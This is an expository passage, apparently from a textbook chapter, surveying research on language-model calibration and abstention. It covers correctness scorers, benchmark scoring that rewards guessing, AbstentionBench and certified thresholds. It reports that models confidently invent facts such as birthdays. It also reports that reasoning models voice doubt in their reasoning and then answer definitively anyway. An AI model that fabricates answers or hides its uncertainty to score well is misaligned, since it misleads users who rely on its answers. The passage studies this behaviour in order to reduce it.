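Unfamiliar inputs are also harder to identify for language models. A language model is trained on so much text that few questions look unlike all of it, but a question can look ordinary even when the model has never learned the answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A familiarity scorer that compared this question with the training text would probably accept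 it, since the text contains many birthdays.

### Predicting whether the model can answer

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest model was well calibrated, and calibration generally improved with size. But replacing the last option with "none of the above" worsened accuracy and calibration. The largest model chose that option too rarely, even after seeing 20 example questions. This is a problem for abstention because "none of the above" is the right choice when every listed answer is wrong.

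For open questions, the researchers had a model write an answer and then asked it whether that answer was true or false. The probability it gave to "true" was poorly calibrated without examples but reasonably calibrated with 20 examples. Showing the model five of its answers to the same question before asking about one of them also helped, mainly when the answers were short.

They also trained a correctness scorer that judges the question before the model has answered it:

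1. Sample 30 answers from the model to each trivia question.
2. Use the share of right answers as the target. If 20 of the 30 are right, the target is two thirds.
3. Add an output to the model, and train it to predict the target from the question alone.

The table shows how well this scorer worked for the largest model on other kinds of task. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. The first four rows are the four training tasks used for the last two columns.

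| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 86.4% | 0.151 | 87.3% | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 92.8% | 0.194 | 98.7% | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 60.6% | 0.431 | 85.3% | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 68.7% | 0.164 | 88.1% | 0.109 |
| School mathematics | 62.4% | 0.200 | 75.2% | 0.121 |

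The scorer trained on trivia ranked arithmetic questions well, but the probabilities it gave them were far off. It gave every story-completion question a low score, so its Brier score there was worse than if it had always predicted 50%. A threshold chosen on trivia would have rejected nearly all of the story-completion questions, including many the model could answer.

More varied training helped the scorer even on school mathematics, which neither version was trained on. But it also changed the scorer from mostly underconfident to overconfident on those problems. In the earlier BERT experiment, training a scorer on unfamiliar questions had similarly helped it on other unfamiliar questions.

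### Calibration after preference training

Most of these results concern models trained only to predict text. Developers usually train chatbots further with reinforcement learning, which rewards the answers that people prefer. Kadavath and colleagues tested such a model and found that its probabilities were badly miscalibrated. They explain that reinforcement learning tends to concentrate probability on whatever earns the most reward.

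Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely repaired calibration on three tests. With two options, this lowers a confidence of 99% to 86%. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature can correct.

Kalai and colleagues explain why the first stage of training, which teaches a model to predict text, favours calibration. Let A be the set of texts to which the model gives more than a certain probability. Let δ be the difference between the total probability the model gives to A and the share of real text that falls in A. If the total is too high, multiplying the probability of every text in A by a factor s slightly below 1, and rescaling all probabilities to sum to one, would reduce the training loss. The slope of the loss at s = 1 has size δ:

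$$\delta = \left|\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{ds}\right|_{s=1}$$

A model trained to a minimum of the loss therefore has δ = 0, provided it is flexible enough to make this adjustment. Reinforcement learning minimises a different loss, so this argument no longer applies. Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart from OpenAI in which GPT-4 is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

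They also prove that a calibrated model must make mistakes about facts that have no pattern, such as birthdays. Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20% of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. By their bound, a model with δ = 0 will almost certainly state a wrong birthday at least 18% of the time. A model can avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but its probabilities no longer match the training text, which usually gave an answer, so later training must teach the model to decline.

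### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage models from declining to answer. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers this way.

They propose stating a confidence target t in each question's instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

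$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score for answering is positive exactly when p is above t, so the best policy is to answer only above that confidence. This is Chow's rule with d = 1 − t. A target of 50% requires a penalty of 1, a target of 75% requires 3, and a target of 90% requires 9. The paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but that would set the target at two thirds.

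Suppose a model is certain to answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a 25% chance on each of the other 40. If it guesses on those 40, it can expect ten more right answers, so it scores 70 for accuracy on average, compared with 60 if it declines. With a target of 75%, each wrong answer subtracts three points, so the 30 expected wrong guesses subtract 90. Guessing then scores −20 on average, while declining still scores 60.

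Kalai and colleagues want the confidence target stated openly because the best policy for declining depends on it. A model that declines whenever its confidence is below 60% does well when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 but badly when it is 9. If every question states its target, one model can adapt its policy and do well at every target.

The calculation shows that accuracy scores reward guessing, but it doesn't show how much the new scores would improve training. Like Chow's rule, the policy of answering only above a confidence target depends on accurate probabilities. A model that is 90% confident in an invented birthday would still give it when the target is 75%.

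### Questions that have no definite answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. One example asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Other questions rest on a false premise, ask for an opinion, concern something nobody knows, or have an answer that changed after the model's training. The benchmark also includes mathematics and science problems with the background removed, leaving only the final question.

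The main measure was the share of these questions on which a model abstained. Pointing out the missing information also counted as abstaining. A smaller language model judged the responses, and its judgements matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

No model did best on every dataset. Results ranged from almost perfect on one set of famous unknowns to almost zero on a set of medical questions. Size made little difference. In the Llama 3.1 family, the model with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well on average as the one with 8 billion. Greater accuracy didn't always help either, and on questions with outdated answers, the more accurate models tended to abstain less.

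Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem in writing before answering. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of these with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models were 24% worse at abstaining on average, and they were worse even on mathematics, for which developers had specifically trained them. They often invented missing information, or expressed doubt in their written reasoning and then gave a definite answer. Allowing longer reasoning raised accuracy but generally made abstention worse.

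This pattern is consistent with Kalai and colleagues' argument, because reasoning training usually rewards correct answers to answerable problems. In a series of models released at successive training stages, the stage that used such rewards reduced abstention.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. Training an output on this internal information might let a model decline problems it would otherwise try to answer. Careful instructions also increased abstention in AbstentionBench, though Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that instructions solve the underlying problem. They tested models from early 2025 or before, so the exact rates don't describe the models of late 2026.

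### Removing part of a video

In January 2026, *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* tested whether a model's confidence falls when it has less evidence. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, first from up to 18 frames and then from six. Its average stated confidence fell only from 83.2% to 80.4%, and the paper concludes from this that the model does not detect when its evidence is insufficient.

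However, accuracy also fell only slightly, from 76.4% to 72.6%, so there was little reason to expect a much larger drop in confidence. At a fixed threshold of 0.71, coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%, but the error rate among the answers stayed at about 9%, so the threshold still worked with fewer frames.

The evidence is stronger for the probabilities of the answer letters, which the study collected with a separate prompt.

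| Frames shown | Accuracy | Average probability of the chosen letter |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 18, from the whole video | 82.4% | 87.1% |
| 6, from the whole video | 81.3% | 87.6% |
| 6, from the first half | 77.3% | 86.1% |
| 6, from the second half | 78.7% | 87.2% |

When Gemini saw only the first half of a video, the gap between its confidence and accuracy grew from about 5 points to 9, and the result was similar when it saw only the second half. With 300 questions, a difference of a few points could be chance, but Gemini's probabilities barely changed even when the frames omitted half of the events.

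### Checking answers with a separate model

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) takes confidence from a separate verifier instead. A language model splits a scientific claim into conditions that must hold for it to be true. The verifier, a second, smaller model, then estimates how strongly each sentence of evidence supports or contradicts each condition. For each condition, the system subtracts the strongest contradiction score from the strongest support score. Its confidence is the largest absolute difference among the conditions essential to the claim.

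The researchers report that abstention greatly reduced errors for six language models, including GPT-5.2. But on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, rejecting the least confident fifth of answers slightly raised the error rate for all six. For GPT-5.2 it rose from 65.0% to 65.6%, and for FLAN-T5, the most accurate of the six, from 44.0% to 46.3%. Their curves show gains only when more answers are rejected. One possible reason is that a single well-supported condition gives the whole answer high confidence, even if the evidence doesn't address the other conditions.

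On the other test, SciFact, rejecting a fifth reduced the error rate from about 60% to 51%. But the published scores imply that every claim in this test had the same correct label, "not enough information". If a system gives that label in a fraction *a* of cases, its F1 score for the label is 2*a*/(1 + *a*), and the average over all three labels is a third of that because the other two score zero. For an accuracy of 0.405, the average is 0.192, which matches the reported score, and the formula also matches the scores of the other five models. With the verifier switched off, the system always gave a non-committal answer and scored 100%. The SciFact result therefore doesn't show that the verifier can separate true claims from false ones.

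### Certified thresholds under shift

Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared trained scores with plain confidence more directly in *SHIFT-JEV*. They used two Qwen3 language models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, to choose among numbered options. They fine-tuned the models on four tasks, applied temperature scaling, and then tested them on nine changed tasks, including banking requests with 77 possible categories, questions on academic subjects, and familiar questions with reordered options.

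Calibration improved considerably, even on the changed tasks. On those tasks, fine-tuning reduced the smaller model's average ECE from 28.9% to 12.6%, and adding temperature scaling reduced it to 8.7%. On familiar tasks, it was 1.8%.

The correctness scorer was a logistic regression that predicted errors from the top probability, the gap between the top two probabilities, the entropy and the number of options. The full system, SHIFT-JEV, added signals such as how much probability the model gave to valid option numbers. The researchers trained the scorers on familiar data and on two other datasets not used for testing.

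Saeed and colleagues chose thresholds with Learn then Test, which here keeps the error rate among the answers at or below a target of 10% with at least 90% probability. This guarantee covers only inputs exchangeable with the calibration data, so they counted failures on the changed tasks. With three training runs and nine changed tasks, each method had 27 tests.

| Model | Score | Coverage | Error rate among answers | Tests above the target | AURC |
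|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Maximum softmax probability | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 | 0.229 |
| | Correctness scorer | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 | 0.228 |
| | SHIFT-JEV | 33.3% | 5.2% | 4 | 0.227 |
| 4 billion | Maximum softmax probability | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 | 0.090 |
| | Correctness scorer | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 | 0.096 |
| | SHIFT-JEV | 60.1% | 6.2% | 6 | 0.095 |

On the smaller model, the trained scores missed the target much less often than plain confidence did, although average AURC within tasks was almost the same. The researchers suggest that the scorer helped by making one threshold work across tasks, since a top probability of 60% means something different with two options than with 77. On the larger model, the differences were small, and SHIFT-JEV missed the target more often than plain confidence.

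The advantage also depended on fine-tuning. Without it, SHIFT-JEV could not certify any threshold for a 10% target on either Qwen model. A plain confidence threshold let the smaller model answer 24.4% of questions and the larger one 52.6%, though it was set using more varied calibration data. At a stricter 5% target, SHIFT-JEV rejected almost everything even after fine-tuning, because it had too few calibration examples to show that a less cautious threshold was safe.

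Familiarity predicted mistakes poorly. Saeed and colleagues measured how far each input's features lay from those of familiar inputs. This distance separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 54% on the smaller model and 50%, or chance level, on the larger. Some unfamiliar tasks were easy, while some academic questions resembled the training data but led to confident mistakes.

The system also did poorly when the researchers removed the correct option from familiar questions, leaving only wrong answers. SHIFT-JEV rejected only about 40% of these questions with either model, compared with about 35% for plain confidence. With the larger model, SHIFT-JEV's rejection rate varied from 14% to 72% between training runs.

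SHIFT-JEV can also update the model when labelled examples of a new task arrive. It keeps an update only if accuracy improves significantly on 80 held-out examples and falls by no more than five points on earlier tasks. After a sequence of new tasks, the smaller model's average accuracy was 70.5%, compared with 66.3% to 68.1% for standard methods. The larger model reached 79.9%, slightly below the standard methods, because SHIFT-JEV rejected a useful update whose benefit was too small to confirm with 80 examples.

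Updating did not always make abstention more useful. In one run, the smaller model's accuracy on banking requests rose to 56%, but the system could not certify a threshold and still rejected every request. On financial news, it answered only five of 400 questions and got two of them wrong.
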